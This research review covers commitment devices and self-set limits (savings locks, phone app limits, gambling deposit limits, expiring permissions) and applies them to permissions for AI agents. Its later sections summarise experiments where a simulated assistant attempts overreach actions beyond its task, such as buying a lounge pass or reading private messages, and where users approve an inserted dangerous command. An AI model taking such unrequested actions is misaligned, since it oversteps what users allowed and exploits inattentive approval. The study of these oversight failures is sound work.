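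Only 27% of the students set all three of their paper deadlines for the last day of the course, and the average deadline for the first paper was about six weeks before the end. A student with perfect self-control would have chosen the last day for all three, because early papers earned no extra credit or early feedback, and anyone could plan to finish early without promising to.

The class that set its own deadlines did worse than the other class, averaging 85.67 against 88.76 on the papers and 77 against 86 on a final project. Everyone in both classes met their deadlines. Much of the difference disappeared when Ariely and Wertenbroch looked only at students who had spaced their deadlines evenly, which suggests that the others had chosen poor dates. But the lottery assigned whole classes, not individual students, to the two conditions, so some other difference between the classes could explain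 the result.

A second experiment avoided that problem by assigning 60 students individually to one of three deadline arrangements. They earned ten cents for each error they found in three long, meaningless texts and lost a dollar for each day they were late. Students with evenly spaced deadlines set for them found the most errors, those who set their own found fewer, and those with only a final deadline found the fewest.

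*Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower* (Burger, Charness and Lynham, 2010) found that imposing regular deadlines on a lengthy task neither reduced procrastination nor made people more likely to finish.

The most encouraging long-term result comes from a company gym. *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise* (Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, 2015) studied workers at a large American firm, a thousand of them according to Chicago Policy Review's *More Money, More Pounds (Off)*. For four weeks, some of the workers could earn payments for using the gym, but the payments alone had only small lasting effects. When the payments ended, the researchers offered some of these workers a commitment contract, to be funded with their own money. This group's behaviour changed significantly, and the change was still detectable several years later. One plausible reason is that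 the contract kept people exercising until going to the gym became routine.

### Commitments that people buy, break and pay for

John designed a savings account that, unlike SEED, committed clients to making deposits. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, clients chose a target, a date, a weekly deposit and the penalty for failing, and were in default if they fell more than two deposits behind. The organisation ran the trial in the Philippines between 2011 and 2013, with 913 households in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods.

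On average, bank savings rose a great deal among people who were offered the account. But John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, found that 55% of the clients who opened one defaulted and lost money. She suggests that they probably chose penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems.

The theory predicts this for partially naive people, who underestimate their own present bias. Suppose a deposit means giving up 100 pesos of spending for a later benefit worth 120, and the saver's β is 0.7. A month ahead, the saver wants to make the deposit. When the day comes, the benefit counts as only 84, so they would rather spend the 100.

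The saver partly foresees this. They believe their β is 0.8, so they expect the benefit to count as 96, which is 4 short of what they need. A penalty of 5 pesos looks like enough, so they open the account with that. They have no reason to choose a larger penalty, since illness or a lost job might force them to pay it.

When the deposit is due, the saver values its benefit at 84 and avoiding the penalty at 5, for a total of 89. The deposit costs 100, so they skip it and pay the penalty. Only a penalty above 16 would have led them to make the deposit. Without the account, they would also have skipped the deposit but paid no penalty.

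A completely naive saver would have expected to make the deposit unaided and would never have opened the account. One who knew their true β would have either set a penalty above 16 or not opened the account. The savers who lose money are those only partly aware of their present bias. John's data fit this pattern. Clients who seemed more aware of their present bias were less likely to open the account and less likely to default, and they chose higher penalties.

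The Philippine smokers also chose their own stakes by deciding how much to deposit. Those who failed the six-month test had an average of 277 pesos in the account, while those who passed had 1,080. All of those who failed had opened the account with the minimum deposit. This doesn't prove that larger stakes would have helped them quit, because smokers who have already relapsed have no reason to keep depositing money they expect to lose. But a penalty that builds up gradually has a weakness, since people can abandon the commitment early and lose very little. The small stakes did at least limit the losses of those who failed.

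In *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health*, Bai, Handel and colleagues (2017) tested several commitment contracts meant to get people with high blood pressure in rural Punjab, India, to see a doctor for preventive care. The sample was 1,725 adults, according to the research network J-PAL (*Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health in India*). Take-up was high for some contracts, but the researchers found no effect on doctor visits. They conclude that a large share of the patients were partially naive, meaning they wanted some commitment but overestimated the strength of the one they had accepted. Their model suggests that such contracts can leave people worse off than having none.

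Despite these failures, commitment savings products may help people on low incomes to save, according to J-PAL (2021), which reviewed twelve randomised evaluations covering 21 such products. The review found no single design that suits everyone.

### Contracts to exercise less

Take-up of a commitment device may not be a good measure of self-knowledge, because people who choose one do not necessarily expect to need it. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) tested this link in a gym attendance experiment with 1,248 people. Participants were offered contracts that gave no reward for signing and only restricted or penalised later choices. Some contracts were for going to the gym more often, and others were for going less often.

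About half of the people who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. The first contract makes sense for someone who expects to skip visits they now want to make, and the second makes sense only for someone with the opposite problem, so at least one of those decisions must have had some other cause. People might have misjudged what the contract was worth to them, wanted to please the researchers, or just tended to say yes.

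Carrera and colleagues also found little connection between accepting a contract and either having present bias or knowing about it. When they gave people information that made them more aware of their bias, demand for the contracts fell. These findings are hard to explain if people sign because they know their own weakness. The fall in demand is more consistent with John's results, because a person who learns how strong their bias is might also realise that the contract is too weak to change their behaviour.

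The contracts increased exercise significantly, but Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering them reduced consumer surplus, roughly the value people received minus what it cost them. They also estimate that a simple payment for each visit would have produced the same average change in attendance more efficiently. The contracts would have looked successful if the experiment had measured only take-up and gym visits.

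The Philippine savings trial gives some contrary evidence. Before the bank offered the account, interviewers asked clients whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and later asked them to choose between the same amounts in six and seven months. About 27.5% were impatient in the immediate choice but more patient in the distant one, which is the pattern present bias produces. Women with this pattern were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account, though this result is as weak statistically as the rise in average savings. For men the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Another 19.8% of clients were more patient in the immediate choice than in the distant one, so the answers contained a good deal of noise.

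Clients might also have wanted to protect their savings from other people. The follow-up found that the offer gave married women more say in household decisions. One woman who missed her savings goal complained that her husband wouldn't let her save because he wanted access to the money, so for her the lock was at least partly a way to keep it from him.

If a quarter of an AI company's users switch on a permission lock, the company therefore can't conclude that a quarter of them expect to give in to temptation. Some might want an excuse to refuse a colleague, and others will have accepted whatever option the setup screen offered. The company would learn more by checking whether those users later tried to loosen the lock and, if so, whether they were glad afterwards that they couldn't.

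### From savings accounts to agents

All this evidence concerns whether people keep their own limits. It has no bearing on whether an agent obeys one.

A permission limit most resembles the SEED account, since a single decision blocks an action until some condition is met. But a permission limit is easier to maintain, because a user who has locked an assistant out of sending mail has nothing further to do, whereas a saver has to keep depositing money and a smoker has to resist cigarettes every day. Permission limits would therefore avoid the problem that left half the SEED accounts at their minimum balance.

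A user who limits their own AI agent is worse off than the participants in these trials because nobody else enforces the limit. The savings and smoking trials relied on a bank to withhold the money, and the MIT course relied on an instructor to deduct marks. The bank's rule that clients show a hospital bill is worth copying because it allowed for emergencies without letting clients decide what counted as one.

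Letting users choose how strict their own commitment is could repeat the problem John found. If a product asked them how long they wanted to wait before a looser permission took effect, many might pick ten minutes when they needed a day. Too short a wait would do less harm than a forfeited deposit, but it might persuade users that they had dealt with the problem.

The take-up rates are a poor guide to how many users would accept a permission lock. The bank persuaded 28% of its clients by visiting them and 11% of smokers by approaching them in the street, and few software companies will recruit users in person. But locking a setting need not put any money at risk, so more people might agree to it.

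The biggest difference between these trials and permission limits is that the trials bind people's own behaviour to a stable goal. A family saving for school fees knows roughly how much it needs and when, and a smoker who wants to quit will probably still want to in six months. A permission limit restricts an agent instead, and the right limit can change as the user learns how reliable the agent is or when a new version of the model replaces it. Keeping "never send" in place for a year is therefore not a success in itself, and a trial of permission locks would have to count the useful work they blocked as well as the harm they prevented.

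A temporary lock on an agent's permissions is also unlikely to leave a lasting habit of restraint. Six months without cigarettes may make the next six easier, and a few months of regular exercise may become a habit that outlasts the contract, but six months of good drafts from the agent give the user more reason to loosen the limit. The lock would work more like a probation period, keeping the user from widening the agent's powers until they have seen enough of its work to judge.

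## Limits people set on phones, gambling accounts and bank accounts

Phones, betting sites and banks already offer limits that work much like those a user might put on an AI agent, though none of these limits restricts an agent. The user chooses the limit on a settings page, software enforces it, and the user can change it later. A locked savings account or a smoker's deposit is less flexible, because the bank keeps the money until a set date or a test. People use phone and gambling limits to restrain themselves, and bank locks mostly to keep thieves out.

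### An app that closes Facebook

The most detailed evidence comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), a randomised trial of phone limits. About 2,000 American adults, recruited in spring 2020, installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded their screen time. A random 60% also received an optional tool for setting a daily time limit on each app.

Phone Dashboard warned users five minutes and one minute before an app's limit ran out, then closed the app. Most users could then "snooze" the limit by choosing how many extra minutes they wanted, which began after a wait of 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each user either one of these waits or no option to snooze.

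Any change to the limit itself took effect the next day. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2020) explain why in the plan they registered for the trial, also called *Digital Addiction*. A limit that starts tomorrow doesn't affect what a person does today, so it shows what they want for their future selves. Unlike a loosening delay, this rule also delayed tightening.

Of the people with the tool, 89% at some point set a limit that would have restricted their earlier use. More than three weeks after the last survey, 78% still had one. Over 12 weeks, access to the tool reduced time on six tempting apps (Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers) by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The reduction was still 19 minutes a day in the final week, so most of the effect lasted.

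However, the limits held only part of the time. If users had never snoozed them, the limits would have cut their earlier use by about 53 minutes a day. The actual reduction was 22 minutes, and Allcott and colleagues attribute most of the difference to snoozing.

Users also moved some of their screen time elsewhere. About 12 of the 22 minutes went to other apps on the same phone. Participants' own estimates suggest that another 4 went to the same apps on other devices, though that figure is less certain. If both figures are right, total screen time fell by only about 6 minutes a day. That may still be a success for someone who wanted to spend less time on Facebook and didn't mind spending more on other apps.

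The same trial paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, with no detectable shift to other apps. Allcott and colleagues do not explain why the results of the two treatments differed.

Carrera and colleagues' gym experiment showed that people accept commitment contracts for reasons unrelated to self-control, and the same may be true of phone limits. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept resetting and using limits for weeks, whereas the gym-goers made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. People who set tighter limits also tended to report more addictive phone use and a stronger wish to cut down. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, though about 42% wouldn't give up anything.

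Participants also seemed to predict their own use fairly well. Those without limits or payments underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just told them their recent average. In the theory's terms, they were partially naive, but only slightly.

Take-up was high partly because the researchers helped people set limits. Their surveys asked people how long they wanted to spend on each app and encouraged them to set matching limits. At the start, only 23% were moderately or very interested in limits. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the tool without this help would have had a smaller effect.

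### How long a wait has to be

The 2021 paper combines the five versions of the snooze button, so its 22-minute effect is an average across people who could override a limit at once and people who couldn't override it at all. Comparing the versions could show how much friction a limit needs. In *Digital addiction*, a 2026 policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song left that comparison to forthcoming work and called the right level of friction an open question. The trial therefore supports limits with some friction, on average, but not any particular delay.

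Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* gives some evidence that strict limits don't drive people away. According to its appendix, 93% of the people who couldn't snooze their limits completed the final survey, compared with 95% of those who could snooze them immediately. Only about 4% of everyone with the tool used an option to turn off the limits permanently. But the researchers paid participants to finish the study and keep the app installed, and a company's customers wouldn't have that reason to stay.

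In theory, a delay works if it outlasts the temptation. Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study by the economist Renjie Bao, who estimated how long temptation lasts using data from an American platform that sells dramas in one-minute episodes. Paying users watched 82.1% more than they had intended, and Bao's model implies that temptation lasted 11.2 minutes on average.

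If the same figure applied to a user who wants 15 more minutes of video, a two-minute wait would leave the first nine of those minutes within the period of temptation, so most of the video would still feel immediate. A 20-minute wait would put all 15 minutes outside that period. However, the figure comes from a model of one kind of entertainment and may not apply to permissions.

Very short waits can also help by interrupting a habit. The app One Sec makes people wait briefly when they open an app they have chosen to restrict, and gives them the option of backing out. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a six-week trial with 280 people in which this cut the number of times they went on to open those apps by 57%. The wait came with an invitation to stop, so the result doesn't show what the wait would do alone. A similar pause might help a user who approves an agent's requests by reflex,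 but it would probably do less for one who has thought about a request and wants the benefit now.

Earlier research reviewed in *SwitchTube* (2026) found that stronger enforcement generally reduces screen time more. *SwitchTube* gives Apple's limits, which have an "Ignore Limit" button, as an example of limits that are too easy to escape. Allcott and colleagues make the same point about Apple's and Google's built-in phone limits, most of which users can override immediately. But a review cited in *Before You Scroll Again* found that users often find rigid lockouts frustrating, which may lead them to abandon the tool.

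### Lower today, raise tomorrow

Gambling regulators require a delay before customers can loosen their limits. Britain's Gambling Commission requires betting sites to refuse further deposits once a customer reaches their deposit limit. Customers can raise the limit only after a 24-hour cooling-off period. Sites must lower a limit immediately on request, according to SBC News (2025), and must remind customers every six months to review their limits. Dutch rules notified to the European Commission also apply a waiting time only to increases.

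The betting site enforces this limit even though it earns more when customers deposit more. Customers have more reason to trust the limit if a regulator can punish the site for not enforcing it. A user who relies on an AI company to delay requests for wider permissions may have no such protection.

No regulator appears to publish how many customers ask for a higher limit and then change their minds during the 24-hour delay. That figure would be the most direct evidence on whether the delay works, though some of them might have opened an account at another site while they waited.

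A gambler can often get around a deposit limit by switching to another site. *A behavioural trial of voluntary opt-out pre-commitment for online wagering in Australia* (Hing, Browne and colleagues, 2021) describes a national scheme that began in 2019. Operators must let customers set binding deposit limits and regularly prompt them to do so, but each limit applies to only one operator. Someone who reaches a $100 limit on one site can therefore deposit another $100 on a different operator's site without waiting.

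The Netherlands is stricter. Since October 2024, players have had to speak to the operator before setting a monthly limit above €350, or €150 for young adults. The operator must then email the player a record of their answers and final limit. Public Gaming's *The Dutch Gambling Authority has released data* reports that far fewer players set such high limits in the first three months, and that contact with operators led more players to lower theirs.

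The share of accounts losing more than €1,000 also fell, from 4% to 1.2%, according to Public Gaming's *Dutch gambling operators concerned as regulator reports rise in black market activity*. But the number of active accounts rose from 1.1 million to 1.19 million as players opened more than one. Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling* reports that the number rose again in the second half of 2025, from 1.29 million to 1.38 million, while the number of players held steady. The Dutch regulator thought the deposit limit had probably caused the increase in accounts.

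Extra accounts make the fall in large losses hard to interpret. Kansspelautoriteit's *Measurement of effects on online gambling* (2026), the Dutch regulator's evaluation, uses data from 29 operators but cannot link accounts that belong to the same person. A player who loses €1,200 on one account is therefore counted as a heavy loser, but a player who loses €600 on each of two accounts is not.

The Dutch figures also come from a before-and-after comparison without a control group. The European football championship increased betting in the months before the new rules, so some decline was likely anyway. Some players may also have moved to unlicensed sites. The safest conclusion is that the rules limited gambling on individual accounts, but their effect on people's total gambling is unknown.

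A limit at the player's bank can cover several betting sites at once. In *Can spending limits in a banking app support safer gambling?* (2023), the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, tested such limits in an online lab experiment. People at little or no risk of gambling harm were more likely to use one of the tools when they were offered a spending limit as well as a complete block on gambling payments. The most common reason for choosing a limit was to set a budget. The researchers warned that spending limits might backfire for some people.

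Customers may also misunderstand what their limit counts. A gross limit counts every deposit, while a net limit subtracts withdrawals. In an example from the Gambling Commission, Jane has a limit of £200 a month, deposits £100 and later withdraws £50. She can deposit another £100 under a gross limit or £150 under a net one. When the Commission tested 458 people on net limits, 44% gave a wrong answer. It decided that only gross limits could be called "deposit limits", and later delayed this rule from June to 30 September 2026, as SBC News' *Commission pushes back deposit limit deadline in midst of UK affordability debate* (2026) reports.

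An assistant's budget has the same ambiguity. If it spends $30 of a $50 allowance and the shop refunds the purchase, the user may think the assistant has $50 left when the software allows only $20, or the reverse.

### Who sets a limit, and how high

The Behavioural Insights Team sent pop-ups or emails to about 24,000 customers of the betting site bet365 who had no deposit limit, but nobody guided them through setting one. Only 861, less than 4%, set a limit, compared with 89% of people in the phone trial. The gap doesn't measure the effect of guidance alone, because the two groups also wanted different things.

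Heirene and Gainsbury (2021), in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, randomly varied the messages that customers of a gambling site received and concluded that the messages may slightly increase limit-setting. Customers who set limits later bet and lost less than those who didn't, but this comparison was not randomised because customers chose whether to set a limit.

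Heirene and Gainsbury's comparison therefore doesn't settle whether limit-setting tools stop gamblers from spending more than they planned. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) had seen no clear evidence that the tools do this.

The options a site offers strongly influence the limits people set. In another trial, the Behavioural Insights Team asked more than 1,700 online gamblers to set a deposit limit. Some saw the site's usual options, some saw a menu of lower amounts with space to enter a higher one, and others saw only an empty box. Removing the high options almost halved the average daily limit. Many of these gamblers evidently had no firm figure in mind, so the company's choice of menu partly determined their limits.

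Setting a limit can increase the behaviour it is meant to reduce. Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes experiments in which people chose how long they could spend on an app during a five-minute task. Having a limit tended to increase the time they spent unless the limit was very low. In the last experiment, people who had to choose a limit between 10 and 40 seconds spent less time than those with no limit. One possible explanation is that people treat a generous limit as an allowance. The user of an AI assistant might similarly approve a $45 purchase in the last week of the month because that month's $50 budget is still unspent.

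These tasks were brief, and the longer phone trial found that self-set limits reduced use. ScienceAlert also reports a 2026 study by Sachdeva and colleagues in which phone use fell further, on average, among people who chose their own limits. A company could let users pick any amount and still avoid starting the menu at $500.

### Savings that can't leave by phone

Since November 2023, banks in Singapore have let customers lock part of their savings against online transfers. The feature, called Money Lock, is meant to stop scammers who gain access to an account. Some banks make the money harder to unlock than to lock by requiring the customer to visit a branch or use a physical card at a cash machine, according to Magzter's *Why Singaporeans Are Okay With Locking Away Over 4B of Their Money*.

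Take-up grew quickly. In March 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2024), the country's central bank, counted more than 78,000 locked accounts holding over S$6.6 billion. By the end of October, more than 181,000 customers had locked away about S$15.8 billion, or roughly S$87,000 each, according to Connected to India's *Over 180,000 Singaporeans used ‘money lock’ feature*. In the March figures, people aged 50 and over made up 44% of users and those under 30 made up 15%. The central bank had no plans to make the lock mandatory.

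Money Lock may be popular because it inconveniences its users so little. Caproasia reports that the money keeps earning the account's usual interest, and that customers of DBS, one of the largest banks, don't have to open a new account. They can also recover the money whenever they are willing to go in person. Laibson argued that people may accept commitment devices that are free or nearly free. Money Lock is nearly free, although most customers probably use it to protect their money from thieves.

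By early 2024, the authorities had received no reports of phishing or malware scams involving locked funds. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The lock was only a few months old, and it wasn't assigned at random, so the people who chose it may already have been unusually careful.

The trip to a branch or cash machine gives the owner time to reconsider, but a scammer who persuades them to unlock the money can still get it. Singapore passed a law in 2025 that lets the police restrict the bank accounts of victims who keep trying to pay a scammer. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) reports 12 such orders by mid-February 2026. Ten of the people affected asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and the police approved their requests. These orders bind the owner, but they are not commitment devices because the police impose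 them.

Of all these tools, Money Lock comes closest to restraining both an agent and its user. An assistant with full access to the user's online banking couldn't move locked money, however it interpreted its instructions. If the bank required a card at a cash machine to unlock the money, the user couldn't release it by tapping "approve" late at night, but could still release it the next morning.

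### Permissions that expire

A permission can also expire automatically unless the user renews it. A user who keeps putting off a review of an old permission will then lose it, whereas under an ordinary setting they would keep it.

Open banking, which lets customers share their bank data with other companies such as budgeting apps, is a large-scale example. European rules required customers to confirm each company's access to each bank every 90 days, using two security credentials. A person who connected one budgeting app to three banks would have confirmed access about 12 times a year. Finextra's *FCA's amendment to the 90 day PSD2 rule comes into effect* describes the rule and how Britain later relaxed it.

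In a policy statement, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, recorded the industry's view that the rule was "onerous, resulting in wasted time, poor customer experiences and high customer drop-out rates" (quoted in Duncan, 2021, *FCA 90-day rule change ‘huge win’ for Open Banking industry*).

Drop-out alone doesn't show that the rule failed. Some customers may have wanted to keep the service but not bothered to find their credentials, and losing them was a drawback of the rule. Others may have stopped using the app months before, and the rule was meant to end its access to their bank data. Both groups count as lost customers. To tell them apart, a regulator could ask lapsed customers whether they had meant to leave, or randomly give some customers an easier way to renew.

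The FCA kept the 90-day interval but made renewal easier. Its stated aim in *PS21/19* (2021) was to remove barriers to growth, innovation and competition, particularly in open banking. Phillips-Jones, writing for the law firm Burges Salmon, adds that the FCA wanted to balance this against protecting customers from unauthorised account access. The changes took effect on 26 March 2022, and the FCA wanted banks to adopt them widely by the end of September.

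Every 90 days, customers now tell the company that uses their data whether it can continue, instead of logging in again with their bank, as OBIE's *FCA publishes changes to 90-day reauthentication rules* (2021) explains. This is easier for customers, but the company asking benefits if they say yes, and they could start accepting the prompt without reading it. An AI company that asked users to renew their agent's permissions would have the same conflict of interest.

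Android, Google's phone operating system, lets app permissions expire without making users renew them regularly. If a user doesn't open an app for a few months, the system withdraws sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera or location, and the app has to ask for them again. The user loses almost nothing, since they weren't using the app. However, the rule depends on when they last opened the app, not on when it last needed a particular permission. Under the same rule, an AI assistant that someone used every day would keep all its permissions, including access to a payment card it hadn't needed for months.

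## Experiments on how people set and apply permissions for agents

Permission prompts are much older than AI agents, and people have rarely paid them much attention. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that few Android users read or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. People also tended to accept consent dialogs automatically if they looked like familiar boilerplate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes in a similar review that people can stop noticing a warning they see repeatedly, an effect psychologists call habituation. The design of a warning also matters, and some browser warnings worked much better than others.

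Agents make permission decisions harder. People who share their location with a map app know roughly what the app will do with it, but when an assistant planning a trip asks to read their bank transactions, they have to decide whether the request is safe and whether it is relevant to the trip. Several recent experiments have tested how people handle such requests. Unlike the evidence on savings accounts and phone limits, these experiments are about agents, but the participants had none of their own money or data at stake.

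### Eighteen actions in one day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the question of advance limits. In it, 113 Americans who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day. The assistant sorted out an inbox and calendar, got the user to the airport and finished planning a trip. The study took about 11 minutes on average, including the questionnaires.

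The assistant took or proposed 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Participants saw a plain description of each action but were not told whether it was necessary for the tasks.

Yan compared three ways of handling permissions. One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. A second group of 44 had automated review, for which a language model had judged each action before the study. The model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the user to decide.

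The remaining 35 people wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

The people who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, those with automated review blocked 53.9%, and the rule-writers blocked 39.6%. After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), or allowed about 1.4 more overreach actions per person. The adjusted gap between the rule-writers and the automated-review group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

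The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9. But writing them took time, and the total time saved was too small to distinguish from chance. Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use, since people write the rules only once. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so the rule-writers apparently didn't notice that they had less protection.

The 35 people in this group mostly chose to decide case by case rather than in advance. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions triggered a prompt. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

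This explains why the rules didn't improve on approving every action, but not why they did worse. An "ask" rule produces the same prompt that the first group saw for everything. The rule-writers were simply more likely to say yes to it, for each of the seven actions:

| Overreach action | Approved by people who decided on every action | Approved by people with automated review | Approved by rule-writers who saw the prompt |
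|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
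| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Overreach here means only that the task didn't call for the action, and many travellers would be glad to have an assistant confirm their flight. But even without the airport call, rule-writers approved 61% of the other six requests when they saw them, compared with 32% among people who decided on every action.

### Whether the rule-writers gave in

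Yan describes the result as a gap between preference and commitment. The experiment provides less evidence than it first seems to for present bias, which would mean that people intended to be strict but gave in when the agent asked.

The experiment tested whether people would set firm limits, but it couldn't test whether they would keep them. All 16 "never" rules held because the software blocked the prohibited actions without letting users reconsider. Nobody broke an "ask" rule either, since approving the prompt is consistent with a rule that leaves the decision open.

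The closest thing to a broken resolution was when people approved an action they had earlier said the assistant should never do. Before the day began, everyone answered eight questions about whether the assistant should do possible actions automatically, ask first or never do them. In 56 cases, a rule-writer answered "never" about an action but later set "ask" for its whole category, so the assistant asked them about it. They approved the action in 24 of those cases, and 17 of the 35 people did this at least once.

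These people may have reconsidered once they saw the actual request. The early question was about an optional add-on or pass "you didn't ask for" and gave no price. The later prompt was an offer to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, and it didn't mention that the user hadn't asked for one. A person could reasonably dislike the idea of unrequested purchases and still think $25 is a fair price for a lounge. Yan says the study cannot show why people changed their answers.

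Participants also had very little temptation to click "Allow". "Allow" and "Deny" took one click each, and participants who refused didn't have to write an email themselves. Present bias could have a much larger effect with a real assistant, where saying no often means doing the job yourself.

Participants set many of the "ask" rules because the categories were broad. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport. Ten of the 16 "never" rules covered private information. The other six blocked 11 overreach actions but also 11 necessary ones. People also seem to have used "ask" when they wanted different things within one category. In 66 of the 140 person-category pairs, the participant had answered the two early questions about the category differently, and 53 of those pairs got "ask" rules.

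The private information category is a cleaner test because both of its actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything legitimate. Yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", while 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow". The 23 then approved 32 of the 46 requests they saw. But they didn't know in advance that every request would be overreach, and a person who wants help with email may expect the assistant to need some private information. This kind of uncertainty makes flexibility valuable in Amador, Werning and Angeletos's model.

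Broad categories can't be the whole explanation, however. In 22 cases, people had answered "allow" to both early questions or "never" to both, so a firm rule would have matched their stated wishes, but they set that rule in only 11 of those cases.

More specific questions may produce more definite answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 people whether an assistant could share a particular piece of data with a particular tool, such as a social security number with a tax service. On average, people chose "always share" 33.8% of the time and "never share" 10.7%. Their other answers were a yes or no for that occasion only. So about 45% of the answers settled future cases, compared with 19% of the rules in Yan's experiment. This is only weak evidence that narrower rules would help, because the two studies asked about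 different things, and sharing data may be easier to decide on than spending or deleting.

Selection may also explain some of the difference in approvals, but not all of it. Rule-writers saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask", so those who were strictest about private messages never had the chance to refuse the request, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But even if every overreach action that didn't reach a prompt had reached one and been refused, the rule-writers would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. The main result, on the share of overreach blocked, avoids this problem because it counts every action.

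Yan at first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone because it was too small. These later recruits might have differed from the rest. Without them, the gap between rule-writers and people who approved every action was 25 points, slightly larger than with them included. The later recruits therefore didn't create the gap, though the 25-point estimate is rough because it is based on only 16 rule-writers.

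The rule-writers weren't worn out by prompts either. They saw fewer than the people who approved everything and spent slightly longer on each one, about nine seconds compared with eight. The automated-review group saw about as many prompts as the rule-writers and approved fewer of the overreach actions. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, or an assistant that followed their rules seemed more trustworthy. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the groups differed in several ways.

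Its clearest lesson is that people won't necessarily choose "never" when a permission menu offers it, and that counting "ask" rules as limits will overstate how much a product's users have decided in advance.

### One dangerous prompt

Yan told participants that their job was to supervise the assistant, but in ordinary use, people see prompts while trying to do something else. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test closer to ordinary use. An outside research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but thought the study was about coding rather than permissions. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage.

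Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused to approve the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed, so giving both a veto would have stopped 943 commands, almost the same number as the reviewer alone.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after at least 50 other prompts. The automated reviewer's rate didn't change. Since each tester saw only one dangerous command, the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly throughout, so fatigue may not explain all of the decline.

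The setting probably lowered the testers' success rate, because they worked in a test environment where a destructive command couldn't have destroyed their own work. However, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in its announcement that automated review would become the default. The comparison counts only the dangerous commands that the testers and the automated reviewer stopped, and a reviewer can raise that count by blocking more commands overall, including harmless ones.

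Even so, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss as an artifact of the setting. The testers also did much worse than Yan's participants, who blocked 60% of the overreach when they had to approve or reject each action. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, in everyday language, with no other work to do. The testers had to read commands in the middle of a coding task, where nearly all the other prompts were routine. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of its prompts in normal use, so someone who approves them without reading will usually do no harm.

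The two experiments also used automated review differently. Yan's reviewer referred every overreach action to the user, who approved almost half of them, while Anthropic's reviewer can block an action itself. If Yan's reviewer had blocked everything it referred to the user, it would have stopped all seven overreach actions, but also three of the 11 necessary ones, including the ride to the airport. A user might accept that, but the reviewer would then be enforcing its own interpretation of the task instead of a limit the user had written.

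### How attention runs out

A reviewer's approval rate can also rise over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined how people reviewed software changes written by agents. The approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of a reviewer's experience with such changes than in the first. The changes didn't get smaller. Approval of changes written by humans fell, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The study fitted a separate trend for each of 343 reviewers and found that the increase followed a reviewer's experience much more closely than the calendar date.

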